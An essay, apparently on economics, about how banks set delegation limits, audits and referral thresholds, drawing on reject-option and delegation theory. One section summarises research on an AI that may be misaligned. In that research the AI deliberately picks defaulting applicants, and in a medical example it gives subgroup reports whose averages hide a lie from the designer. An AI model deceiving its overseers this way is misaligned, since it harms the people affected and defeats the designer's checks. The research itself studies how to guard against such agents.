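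Even if the manager reports expected loss honestly, a cap on it can send the wrong loans to head office. The manager and the analyst would both refuse an applicant with a 30 per cent chance of default, so referring that loan prevents no loss. Head office's review helps most when the right decision is in doubt.

### Deriving a confidence threshold

Suppose the manager knows the probability p that his decision on a loan is right. Head office would be right with probability q, a wrong decision by either loses L, and a referral costs c more than a local decision. If he decides the loan himself, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If he refers it, the expected cost is (1 − q)L + c. He should refer it when

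(1 − p)L > (1 − q)L + c

which simplifies to

p < q − c/L

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. In the basic example, c is $300. If head office is always right, q is 1. On a $20,000 loan where the bank could lose 40 per cent, L is $8,000 and c/L is 3.75 per cent, so the manager should refer the loan unless he is at least 96.25 per cent sure. On a $200,000 loan with the same loss rate, L is $80,000 and he needs to be 99.6 per cent sure.

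| Possible loss | Confidence needed if head office is always right | Confidence needed if it is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 70% | 68% |
| $8,000 | 96.25% | 94.25% |
| $80,000 | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| $800,000 | 99.96% | 97.96% |

As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches q but never exceeds it. A manager who is 99 per cent sure shouldn't refer a loan to an analyst who would be right 98 per cent of the time, however large the loan is, because the referral would make a loss more likely.

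When central hours are fixed, c should include the shadow price of attention. In the earlier example with 500 hours, that price is $41 an hour, so the analyst's four hours add $164 and raise c from $300 to $464. The confidence threshold for a possible loss of $8,000 then falls from 96.25 to 94.2 per cent.

The two possible errors rarely cost the same. If the bank approves the $20,000 loan and the borrower defaults, it loses $8,000. If it refuses a good borrower, it loses only the profit, perhaps $400. If the analyst is always right, the manager should approve the loan when the chance of default is below 3.75 per cent, refuse it when the chance is above 25 per cent and refer it in between. So he needs to be 96.25 per cent sure of repayment before approving a loan, but only 25 per cent sure of default before refusing one. Within the range where he should refer the loan, doing so saves the bank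 at most about $81.

### The size limit as a special case

Let ℓ be the share of a loan that a wrong decision loses, so that L = ℓx for a loan of size x. The manager should refer the loan when (q − p)ℓx is greater than c. If p, q and ℓ are the same for every loan, that means referring every loan larger than

t* = c / ((q − p)ℓ)

This is the earlier size limit, with (q − p)ℓ as the quality gap. In the basic example, q − p is one percentage point and ℓ is a half, so the limit is $60,000. The confidence rule therefore reduces to a size limit when the manager is equally sure of every decision.

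Real managers are surer of some decisions than others, and a bank can gain a lot by using this. Suppose the one-point average gap comes entirely from the doubtful tenth of loans, on which head office is right ten percentage points more often than the branch. The quality gap on those loans is then 5 per cent, and the bank should refer only the doubtful loans above $6,000. Head office would decide 761 loans a year, and the bank would save $456,000 compared with leaving everything to the branches, whereas the $60,000 size limit saves $144,000.

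The manager would have to recognise the doubtful loans. If he spotted only half of them, the saving would fall to $228,000, still more than the size limit alone would save. The bank could then add a size limit of $114,000 for the loans he feels sure about. This would catch some of the doubtful loans he missed and raise the total saving to about $281,000. If he spotted fewer than about a third of the doubtful loans, the size limit alone would save more than relying only on his confidence.

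### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned costs to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The machine should sometimes refuse to name a character, which is now called the reject option. In a better-known paper of 1970, Chow showed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) summarised the rule, which is that the machine should reject whenever the probability that its best guess is correct is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If a rejection costs c and an error costs L, the threshold is 1 − c/L, the same as the manager's threshold when head office is always right.

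Chow also solved the problem for a machine that may reject only a certain share of characters, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). A head office with fixed hours has a similar limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that the same kind of rule is best whether the designer sets a penalty for each rejection, a maximum average loss on the accepted cases or a minimum share of cases to accept. Only the value of the threshold changes. A bank that can't put a price on its analysts' time can choose how many loans they should see and work back to the confidence its managers need.

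Chow's rule does not depend on who handles a rejected case or how well. Later work on "learning to defer" trains a program to choose between deciding a case and passing it to an expert, who may also be wrong. In Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the best rule when there is no penalty for asking is to defer if the expert is more likely than the program to be right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) includes a penalty for asking, which gives the rule derived above with the loss from an error set to 1.

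Jitkrittum and colleagues also showed that an agent can safely look only at its own confidence if the expert is equally reliable on every case, since q is then a constant. The agent may go wrong if the expert is a specialist. Suppose the manager is 80 per cent sure about both an exporter and a local restaurant, while head office would be right 97 per cent of the time about the exporter and 70 per cent about the restaurant. He should refer the exporter and keep the restaurant, but he can't work that out from his own confidence, which is the same for both. A low p is also no reason to refer a case that is unpredictable for everyone, as when nobody can predict with more than 60 per cent accuracy whether a new restaurant will become fashionable.

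A bank with several levels of authority has a different q for each. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that when several experts all cost the same, the agent should ask the one most likely to be right, unless the agent is at least as likely to be right. In a bank the higher levels usually cost more, so the manager would have to compare q − c/L for each. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability change over time, as it would if analysts made more mistakes when overloaded. In that case the manager should refer fewer loans in a busy month, even if his own judgement hasn't changed.

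### When confidence is wrong

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose a manager says he is 97 per cent sure of a group of $20,000 loans but is right about only 92 per cent of them. He keeps them all, and his mistakes cost the bank an average of $640 a loan, when a referral to an analyst who is always right would have cost an extra $300. The bank can find this out by recording how sure he says he is and comparing it with what happens, but it may wait years for enough loans to go bad. (An AI model can apply the same rule, though whether models do is a separate question.)

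Small errors in the agent's confidence often don't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent needs to know only which side of the threshold it is on. A manager deciding on a $20,000 loan doesn't need to know whether he is 97 or 99 per cent sure if both are above the threshold. If he is overconfident about one kind of borrower, the bank can set a higher threshold for that kind. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a similar remedy for machines, since Chow's single threshold is no longer best when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

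Unfamiliar cases are harder, because the agent may be very sure without good reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), therefore distinguishes rejecting a case because it is unlike any in the training data from rejecting one because it is ambiguous. A manager who has made two hundred restaurant loans may feel just as sure about his first loan to a biotechnology firm. The bank could tell him to refer any loan in an industry where his branch has made fewer than, say, five. That rule uses less information than his confidence does, but head office can check whether he followed it.

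### Irreversible decisions and rare large losses

A decision that the bank can reverse puts less money at risk. Suppose the bank opens a $200,000 credit line and can freeze it after a month, by which time it could have lost at most $8,000. If head office is always right, the manager needs to be 96.25 per cent sure to decide without it. If the bank instead pays out the whole sum at once and could lose $80,000, he needs to be 99.6 per cent sure.

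Making an irreversible decision now also means giving up the chance to learn more first. Suppose the manager is 90 per cent sure that a developer is creditworthy, he would lose $80,000 if he were wrong, and audited accounts due in a month will settle the question. Approving the loan now has an expected loss of $8,000. If waiting costs $400 in lost business, he should wait. Referring the loan today wouldn't help if the analyst also needs the accounts.

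The bank can therefore use irreversibility as a separate criterion. It might require a referral before a branch releases security or forgives a debt, but let the branch freeze a credit line of the same size without one. Irreversibility, like the amount, is easy to check. It would be a poor criterion alone, because even a small loan is hard to take back once the borrower has spent the money.

Expected loss is an average, which is misleading when the possible loss is very large. BIS doesn't let banks use a probability of default below 0.05 per cent when they calculate expected loss, except for loans to governments. At that probability, and with 40 per cent of the loan lost in a default, a $600 cap on expected loss would let a branch lend $3 million. A $30,000 loan with a 5 per cent chance of default has the same expected loss, but a default would cost the bank about $12,000 instead of $1.2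 million. The Canadian regulator's guideline, OSFI (2026), bases the capital a bank needs on measures of unexpected as well as expected losses.

A bank can allow for this by giving extra weight to losses that would threaten it. If every dollar lost beyond $500,000 does three dollars of harm, because the bank would have to raise new capital on bad terms, a $1.2 million loss counts as $2.6 million of harm. The average harm from the $3 million loan is then $1,300, so the branch would have to refer it.

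That calculation still relies on the 0.05 per cent default rate, which is very hard to verify. At that rate only one such borrower in 2,000 defaults, so a bank with a few hundred of them can't tell from its own records whether the true rate is 0.2 per cent, which would make the expected loss $2,400. The manager's confidence is no easier to check. With $1.2 million at stake, and assuming head office is always right, he would need to be 99.975 per cent sure. That allows one mistake in 4,000 loans, and he will never decide that many loans of this size. The bank should therefore keep a dollar limit for losses it couldn't absorb, whatever the rating and however sure the manager is.

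## When the agent wants something different from the principal

A branch manager who knows his borrowers perfectly may still lend them the wrong amount, because he enjoys running a bigger branch or wants to be popular in the town. So far such motives have entered only as m, one part of the quality gap. But a limit also changes how much such a manager lends and what he tells head office, so the bank has to allow for his motives when it sets the limit.

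Let s be the loan head office would make to a borrower if it knew everything the manager knows. The manager always prefers to lend s + b, where b is his bias.

The economic theory of delegation assumes that the bank can't pay him for loans that turn out well, which is roughly true when loans take years to go bad and luck plays a large part. Head office can only decide which amounts he may lend, and he picks the one he likes best. In the simplest version, head office reviews nothing, so a borrower who needs more than the largest allowed amount gets only that amount.

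*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) reviews earlier work on this problem. Holmström (1977, 1984) proved that a best set of allowed decisions exists but didn't work out what it looks like. Melumad and Shibano (1991) found it for particular preferences and a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek extended the solution to general distributions with a constant bias. Their later paper, *Optimal delegation* (2008), gives conditions under which the best set is a single interval, and shows that these hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. For a manager who always wants to lend too much, the interval amounts to a cap on lending.

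### Deriving the best cap

Suppose the harm from a wrong loan grows with the square of the error, so that an error twice as large does four times the harm. With a cap of c, the manager lends s + b whenever he can and c otherwise. The error is b if the right loan is below c − b, and the distance between c and s if it is above. With f(s) as the density of right loan sizes, the expected loss is

L(c) = ∫₀^(c−b) b² f(s) ds + ∫_(c−b)^∞ (c − s)² f(s) ds

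Raising the cap slightly moves the boundary between the two integrals. At the boundary the error is b on both sides, so those effects cancel and leave

L′(c) = 2 ∫_(c−b)^∞ (c − s) f(s) ds

At the best cap this is zero, which gives

c = E[s | s ≥ c − b]

The cap should equal the average of the right loan sizes for the borrowers it affects. They all receive the same amount, so head office should choose the cap as if it were setting a single loan size for the whole group.

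If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the average right loan above c − b is halfway between c − b and 1. Setting that average equal to c gives a cap of 1 − b. Suppose right loans are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, as in the earlier comparison between delegating and asking for a report. A manager who wants to lend $10,000 too much should have a cap of $90,000. Every borrower whose right loan is above $80,000 gets $90,000, and every other borrower gets $10,000 too much.

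| Bias | Best cap | Average error with the cap | Average error with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| $30,000 | $70,000 | $21,000 | $30,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Without a cap, the manager with a bias of $30,000 does worse than a rule of lending everyone $50,000, but with a cap he does better than that rule. At a bias of $50,000 he wants to lend everyone at least $50,000, so the cap always binds and he has no discretion left. The best cap stays at $50,000 for any larger bias.

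Head office also has to keep its promises. If it cut the manager's requests to correct for his bias, he would go back to the vague reports that Dessein described. Alonso and Matouschek's principal deals with one agent after another and can gain from keeping its promises, because later agents will reveal less if it breaks them. The published version, *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007), reports that when the bias is small, a threshold is the best rule for any smooth distribution.

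### Why the distribution matters again

The basic formula for a delegation limit doesn't depend on the number of loans of each size, because moving that limit affects only the loans right at it. Raising a cap gives a little more money to every borrower above it, so head office has to know how much more those borrowers need. The loans right at the cap hardly matter, because the manager would lend those borrowers almost the same amount anyway.

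Writing x for c − b turns the condition for the best cap into

b = E[s − x | s ≥ x]

The right-hand side is the mean excess, which is the average amount by which the right loan exceeds x among borrowers whose right loan is more than x. Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as the mean excess is larger than the bias. In the uniform example, the mean excess falls steadily from $50,000 to zero as x rises. It reaches $10,000 when x is $80,000, which gives the $90,000 cap.

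In an exponential distribution, by contrast, the mean excess is the same at every size. If the average right loan is $15,000, then borrowers who need more than $40,000 need $55,000 on average, and those who need more than $100,000 need $115,000. A manager with a bias of $10,000 should have no cap. If his bias is $20,000, he should have no discretion, and every borrower should get $15,000. If his bias is exactly $15,000, it makes no difference where the cap is. When a bank thinks its manager's bias is close to the average right loan, a small change in its estimate can move it from setting no cap to allowing no discretion.

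With the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution from the main example, the mean excess grows with loan size. At $60,000 it is $120,000. Any cap would leave a few borrowers so far short of what they need that the expected squared error would be infinite, so under the formula it is best to have no cap, whatever the bias. This doesn't contradict Alonso and Matouschek, who assume a largest possible loan, near which the mean excess has to shrink to zero. But it is a good reason not to take the cap too literally for large loans. If a company needed $5 million, a bank would have someone at head office look at the request rather than lend it only $90,000.

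Even without review, a cap isn't always the best limit. Ball and Gao (2024) consider an agent who must make an effort to learn the right decision. Forbidding some middle amounts as well as the highest ones can then help, because an agent who has learned nothing would otherwise settle for a middle amount. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, look at choices between separate options, such as brands of equipment whose prices the firm knows but whose quality only the operator can judge. If the values of the options are independent, the best price cap achieves at least a third of what the best list of permitted brands would. That guarantee is weak, but the best list is computationally hard to find, while a firm can find the best cap by trying one for each price.

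### Paying to check the larger requests

An audit is a paid check that reveals what the manager knew in one case. Suppose an audit costs $200 and shows the right loan exactly, and head office then refuses any loan the manager has exaggerated. Right loans are again spread evenly up to $100,000, and the manager's bias is $30,000. An error of $10,000 costs the bank $50, one of $20,000 costs $200, and one of $30,000 costs $450.

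Under the best rule of this kind, borrowers get $20,000 without an audit, and head office audits the manager's request when he claims that the borrower needs more than $40,000. A borrower who needs $40,000 but gets $20,000 is $20,000 short, which does $200 of harm, the same as the cost of an audit. The $20,000 is also the average right loan for the borrowers that head office doesn't check.

| Cost of an audit | Loan without an audit | Audit if the right loan exceeds | Share audited | Average cost per loan |
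|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14,100 | $28,300 | 72% | $81 |
| $200 | $20,000 | $40,000 | 60% | $147 |
| $400 | $28,300 | $56,600 | 43% | $249 |
| Above $450 | Manager's choice up to $70,000 | Never | 0% | $270 |

As audits get more expensive, the bank leaves more loans unchecked. Once audits cost more than the $450 of harm done by the manager's bias, the bank lets him choose under the cap derived earlier. The sudden jump at $450 is probably due in part to the even spread of loan sizes. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, reached the same general conclusion about firms allocating money to projects. In their model, firms delegate more when investigating proposals is more expensive, because delegation saves that cost. Their argument depends on the assumption that the lower manager's preferences are similar, though not identical, to his superior's. If the bank's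 manager wanted something very different from what the bank wanted, the bank would respond to expensive audits by fixing the loan amount instead of letting him choose.

The rule gives some borrowers too much and others too little. When an audit costs $200, a borrower who needs $5,000 gets $20,000, and so does one who needs $35,000. An earlier paper, *The Capital Budgeting Process, Incentives, and Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1996), found the same pattern in firms, which invest too much when capital is unproductive and too little when it is productive. The underfunded projects can make headquarters look too strict, but raising the standard amount would waste more money on the overfunded ones.

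### A spending account and a size limit

A bank deals with the same manager for years, so it can also discourage him from lending too much today by reducing how much he may lend later. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) works out how a headquarters should combine this with audits.

In his model, investment projects arrive at random times, and only the division manager sees when they arrive and how good they are. The manager gets a private benefit from every dollar spent, even if the project is bad. Headquarters never observes how a project turns out, but it can pay a fixed cost for an audit that reveals the project's quality with certainty.

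1. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time.
2. The manager may spend the balance on any project without asking.
3. Headquarters sets a size threshold. If the manager thinks a project deserves more than that, he can pass it up.
4. Headquarters audits every project he passes up. If the audit confirms his claim, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves his account alone. If it doesn't, his balance goes to zero.

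For a bank, the account would be a sum the branch can lend, and the threshold would be the delegation limit. The account also caps the branch's total lending, which the delegation limit alone does not do.

The account works because it makes lending now and lending later equally valuable to the manager. Suppose he gets a private benefit worth 25 cents from each dollar he lends, and values a benefit today 12 per cent more than the same benefit in a year. Lending $40,000 today is worth $10,000 to him. If he waits and the account grows by 12 per cent, he can lend $44,800 next year. That is worth $11,200 to him then, or $10,000 today. He gains nothing from making a poor loan now, because it uses up money he could lend later for the same private benefit. He is therefore willing to divide the money between present and future borrowers as headquarters would want.

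The manager would spend the account at once if it grew more slowly and hoard it if it grew faster. The 12 per cent rate applies only if headquarters never audits. If headquarters does audit, the manager can also expect large projects that are not charged to his balance, so headquarters should top up the account more slowly.

Audits are worthwhile only for large projects, for much the same reason as referrals in the basic formula. An audit costs the same regardless of project size, but paying for a larger project from the account does more harm because it leaves the branch less for good loans that come along later. If a branch has $200,000 in its account, a $10,000 loan barely affects the next borrower, while a $150,000 loan could force the branch to turn good borrowers away for months. Malenko shows that headquarters should audit a large enough project even when the account could easily cover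 it.

He also explains why the audited project should leave the balance unchanged. The audit has already stopped the manager from exaggerating, so taking money out of his account as well would only restrict later projects. Leaving the balance unchanged also gives him no reason to hide a large project by splitting it into smaller ones, because the project takes nothing from his account if he refers it and a lot if he doesn't.

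In every numerical case Malenko tried, more expensive audits raised the threshold, but he did not prove that they always do. He also lets headquarters use a second, cheaper audit that sometimes reveals nothing. Headquarters should then use the cheaper audit for medium projects and the reliable one for large projects. When the cheaper audit reveals nothing about one of the larger medium projects, the manager has to pay part of the cost from his account, because the threat of being caught is no longer enough to keep him honest.

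Firms do use thresholds of this kind. Malenko cites a survey by Hoang and colleagues (2017) of 115 firms, in which 97 per cent required central approval above a set amount and divisions spent about 40 per cent of capital without that approval. But firms might use thresholds because reviewing small projects isn't worth the time, so the survey doesn't show that they use them for Malenko's reasons. A better test would be to check his prediction that spending from the account reduces a division's later investment, while spending that headquarters has audited and funded does not.

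The most doubtful part of the model is the manager's patience. He behaves well because he is exactly indifferent between lending now and lending later, which requires headquarters to know how he values the future. A branch manager who expects a transfer in six months has little use for next year's balance and will spend it. Banks also eventually observe defaults, which the basic model rules out. In an extension where headquarters sees some successes, Malenko shows that it should add to the account after a success and reduce it otherwise. A bank could do this, though a manager might move on before his loans go bad.

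### When the principal doesn't know the distribution

The cap on a biased manager depends on how large the right loans tend to be, and a bank opening its first branch in a new country may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks what a principal should do if she knows only the range of possible right decisions and the agent's bias. It measures each rule by its worst regret, the largest expected squared error the rule can produce for any one borrower, compared with knowing the right loan.

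The fixed rule with the smallest worst-case error is one of two extremes. If the right loan can be anywhere from zero to $100,000, the bank can give the manager a free hand when his bias is below $50,000 and lend everyone $50,000 when it is above. No fixed rule in between does better, because if the manager's choice depends at all on what he knows, he will lend some possible borrower too much by at least the amount of his bias.

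With a bias of $30,000, the $70,000 cap still does no harm by this standard, because the worst error is $30,000 with or without it. The cap also lowers the average error if the loans turn out to be evenly spread. Not knowing the distribution is therefore a poor reason to remove a cap that is high enough not to increase the worst error.

The bank can improve the worst case by choosing the rule at random. Suppose the bias is $50,000. The bank lends every borrower $25,000 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the manager choose any amount from $50,000 to $100,000. The first rule is bad for borrowers who need a lot and the second is bad for those who need little, so mixing them avoids the full loss from either. He and colleagues show that the worst regret falls from the equivalent of a sure $50,000 error to the equivalent of a sure error of about $43,300.

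Their best rule reduces this to about $40,800. It always allows a default amount, here also $40,800, and never allows an amount between that and $59,200. Sometimes it also lets the manager choose from a range above the gap, with a randomly set top and bottom. The rule leaves the gap because a manager whose borrower needs nothing would still like to lend $50,000. He would take $45,000 if it were available, but $59,200 is as far from what he wants as the default is, so he stays with the default. He would choose an amount above the gap only if the borrower had a better case.

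The gain from all this depends heavily on the bias.

| Bias | Worst error under the best fixed rule | Equivalent error under the best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Less than $1 lower |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $28,500 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $40,800 |

Randomizing isn't worth the trouble of explaining it when the manager is only mildly biased. The rule's one practical strength is that it remains the best choice if the bank knows only an upper bound on the bias.

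The bank's problem is hardest when the distribution's mean excess equals the bias throughout the range in which the manager has discretion. As in the exponential example, the bank then can't gain by moving the cap. Real loans may not follow such a distribution. He and colleagues cite other work in which the principal knows the distribution's mean, and the best rule is again a single range, sometimes with random ends. For a bank, the model's weakest point seems to be its assumption that the principal knows nothing about the distribution. After a year of lending the bank has records, which a rule designed for someone who knows nothing would ignore. If the ends of the range were random, the bank would also have to tell branch managers that their authority depended on a lottery, and then keep to the result.

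### An AI whose aims are unknown

He and colleagues assume that the principal knows which way the agent leans, but someone using an AI system may not. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who delegates decisions to an AI that is either aligned, meaning it pursues the designer's goal, or misaligned, which in their worst case means it pursues the opposite. They write mainly about medical treatment, but the same setup applies to a loan decision.

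Suppose a bank gains 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 1 on each that isn't, and that 40 of every 100 applicants would repay. Knowing only this, the bank refuses everyone and gets zero. An AI that knows more about each applicant might pick out those who would repay, or might deliberately pick out those who wouldn't. The bank can't follow the AI's reasoning, but it can fix how many applicants the AI approves and restrict the information it sees.

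With unlimited information and a quota of 40, the aligned AI approves the 40 good applicants and the bank gains 40. The misaligned AI approves 40 bad applicants and the bank loses 40. Restricting the AI's information can improve this tradeoff, but only if the bank restricts the right kind.

| Information the AI can have | Quota | Result if aligned | Result if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 40 | +40 | −40 |
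| Nothing that puts an applicant's chance of repaying below 20% | 25 | +25 | −15 |
| Nothing that puts an applicant's chance of repaying above 80% | 50 | +30 | −50 |

In the second row, the AI may be able to identify 25 applicants who are certain to repay, while the other 75 each have a 20 per cent chance of repaying. A misaligned AI approves 25 of those 75, and about 5 of them repay. The bank risks 15 to gain 25. In the third row, the bank risks 50 to gain 30, because the AI can still find applicants who are certain to default.

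The main result about information is that when most applicants in a group would default, the bank should let the AI see evidence that an applicant will certainly repay, but may want to withhold evidence that one will certainly default. The bank was going to refuse these applicants anyway, so evidence of certain default is most useful to an AI that wants to approve the wrong people. When most applicants would repay, the advice reverses.

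Fudenberg and Liang also show that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only for groups whose known success rate is close to a half, and extend its use to more predictable groups as the designer accepts more risk. If only 10 in 100 applicants would repay, the bank can't rule out chances below 20 per cent, because the average is only 10 per cent. Ruling out chances below 5 per cent gives a possible gain of 5.3 and a possible loss of 4.7, so the gain is barely larger than the loss.

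An example in the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), shows why checking an AI's overall figures isn't enough. A treatment helps 40 per cent of patients, and some characteristic divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Everyone in the smaller group would benefit and no one in the larger group would, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and no one in the smaller group would. This also averages 40 per cent across all patients, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats the larger group, whom the treatment harms.

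The weakest assumption is probably that the designer can limit how much the data reveal without knowing what they predict. A bank can remove details or group them into broad categories, but to be sure that no combination puts an applicant's chance of repaying below 20 per cent, it would need to know a lot about who repays. The worst case is also extreme, because it assumes that the AI knows everything, opposes the bank completely, and happens to have data that allow the most harm. The designer has to choose how much weight to give this case, and the model offers no way to estimate that weight.

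### When a biased agent is still worth using

A principal who can put probabilities on the agent's aims has a simpler question to answer, which is whether the agent's knowledge makes up for its bias. With squared errors, suppose the manager's judgement is typically off by σ_L in either direction on top of his bias, while head office has no bias and is typically off by σ_H. Ignoring the cost of time, the bank should let him decide if

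b² + σ_L² < σ_H²

A manager who lends $10,000 too much and is otherwise off by $10,000 is better than an analyst who is off by $20,000. In thousands of dollars, the manager's squared bias plus his squared error is 10² + 10² = 200, while the analyst's squared error is 20² = 400. If the manager's bias were $20,000, his total would be 500 and the analyst would be better.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) develop this comparison for AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They describe an agent by how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and what they call its reach, the actions open to it. They distinguish between handing over every possible decision and handing over decisions of a particular kind.

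Handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with its ranking of any two actions. Otherwise, she would do better to make at least one choice between two actions herself. An agent that is nearly always right about loans but slightly too fond of large ones fails this test, because someone could construct a decision where that preference determines its choice.

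Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the principal thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and must accept or refuse a bet on it. The agent is badly underconfident, putting the chance at 60 per cent when rain is certain and 40 per cent when it is impossible. If a bet costs 50 cents and pays $1 for rain, the agent accepts only when it will rain, so the principal should let it choose. At 90 cents the agent refuses even when rain is certain, but the principal would have refused too on her own. Delegating never leaves her worse off, whatever the price of the bet, even though she would sometimes disagree with the agent's choice if she knew what it believed. The same agent could do badly on other bets.

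A delegation limit can confine an agent to decisions of a particular kind. A biased but well-informed manager may be the better judge of loans below $60,000 but dangerous with larger ones, so the bank can let him decide only the smaller loans.

A more capable agent is harder to compare with its principal because it faces different decisions from the ones the principal would have faced. Suppose a firm's own staff find purchases that save it $150 each. An AI agent searches more widely and finds purchases that save $200, but its preference for certain suppliers wastes 10 per cent of that. The firm still saves $180 and should use the agent. But if one in a hundred of the agent's purchases is instead a $5,000 mistake that the staff would never have been in a position to make, the average saving falls to about $128 and the firm should keep its staff. Testing the agent on the staff's old purchases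 would not have revealed the problem.

The framework assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and goals and always choose what they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds for systems built on neural networks, but argue that delegation should be even harder when it doesn't hold. The principal also needs probabilities for the agent's values and for the decisions it will face, which is a more practical difficulty. Fudenberg and Liang's approach doesn't need these probabilities, but it has to plan around an extreme case instead. A bank can estimate a manager's bias from a few years of his loans, but a newly installed AI system has a short record that may come mostly from easy cases.

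## Stopping evasion, testing the limit and changing it

At a limit of $60,000, a manager who wants to lend a developer $100,000 can write two loans of $50,000 and approve both himself. Splitting the loan lets him avoid the write-up, the wait and the risk that head office refuses. Given the example's quality gap, the branch's decision adds $500 to the bank's expected losses, whereas a referral would have cost $300, so each such split costs the bank $200. The true cost is probably higher, because managers have most reason to split the loans they expect head office to refuse.

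A manager can also trim a loan to fit the limit. Cutting a $62,000 request to $60,000 does the bank almost no harm, since even at the full amount a branch decision would have cost it only $10 more than a referral. Splitting a $400,000 loan into seven small ones costs it $1,700. The bank should therefore worry much more about split loans than about trimmed ones. Both show up in its records as an unusual number of loans just under the limit, which economists call bunching.

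### Measuring bunching

To measure bunching, a bank has to estimate how many loans it would have made just under the limit if there were no limit. Palguta and Pertold (2017) did this for Czech public purchasing. Officials had to hold auctions that any firm could enter until a reform in July 2006. The reform let them choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts expected to be worth less than a threshold, as long as they invited at least five. For construction, the threshold was 20 million koruna, about $1 million.

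A longer version of the study, a chapter of Palguta (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. It counts contracts in bands 250,000 koruna wide and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold. The excess is the number of contracts in those three bands beyond what the curve predicts.

| Type of contract | Excess contracts | Excess, as a multiple of one normal band | Rise in the last band after the reform |
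|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 156% |
| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | 113% |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 182% |

The excess came to 11 per cent of all the contracts that officials awarded under the new procedure.

The last column comes from a second method, which compares the same band before and after the reform. This method is more reliable because people like round numbers. Even before the reform, construction contracts piled up at about every million koruna, which would look like manipulation when compared with a smooth curve. A bank with a $60,000 limit has the same problem, since some borrowers would ask for exactly that amount anyway. It should count its loans before it introduces or moves a limit, so it has a baseline.

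The manipulation looks suspicious. Palguta and Pertold found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide who owned them. In a separate study of about 15,300 Czech tenders, Palguta found that the winners of manipulated tenders faced fewer competing bidders.

But Czech officials didn't need to split anything. They set the expected value themselves, and bids could exceed it, so they could write down a lower estimate. A spike under a limit doesn't show how people are evading it, but a bank can learn more by checking which loan sizes are rarer than expected. In the example's distribution, about 76 loans a year should fall between $50,000 and $60,000, and about 27 between $100,000 and $120,000. If the bank finds 116 and 7 instead, managers have probably cut twenty large loans in half. If the missing loans are just above $60,000, managers are probably trimming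 loans to fit under the limit.

Bunching can also be a sign that the limit is too strict. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found a lot of bunching in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. According to a VoxEU column about the study, getting round very strict rules may improve the quality of purchasing as well as make abuse easier. A bank that finds bunching should therefore look at how the bunched loans turned out before it punishes anyone.

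### Counting the borrower's total debt

The simplest remedy is to apply the limit to everything a borrower owes. Under the rules in CustomsMobile's *Title 12*, an American Farm Credit association needs prior approval from the regional bank that supervises it for any loan that would take a borrower's total obligations above an amount the bank has set. With a limit like this, the branch would then decide on the developer's first $50,000 loan and send the second to head office.

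The rule also delays harmless loans. A borrower who owes $55,000 and wants another $10,000 for a van now has to wait for an analyst. The bank could let branches add a modest percentage to what a higher level has already approved, as Repco Bank does. A manager might also get around the rule by putting the second loan in the name of the developer's brother or another of the developer's companies, so the bank has to add up loans to connected borrowers.

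A purchase leaves no debt to add up, so a firm that limits purchases has to count spending over a period. If its buyers may spend up to $60,000 with one supplier each month, a buyer can place half of a $100,000 order in May and half in June. Applying the $60,000 limit to a whole year would stop this, but it would also send the center routine parts orders from a supplier who bills $8,000 a month. The firm could use both rules, with a higher limit for the year. Malenko's spending account instead reduces the motive to split, because a manager who splits a large project has to pay for it from his own balance.

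Faster referrals would help too. If head office takes two months to answer, even an honest manager with a good borrower will be tempted to split the loan. He has much less reason to split it if the answer comes in two days.

### How many small loans to audit

A computer can check every new loan for others in the same name, but it won't detect one taken out in the name of the borrower's brother. The bank needs audits to find such loans, because head office normally sees only summaries of lending below the limit.

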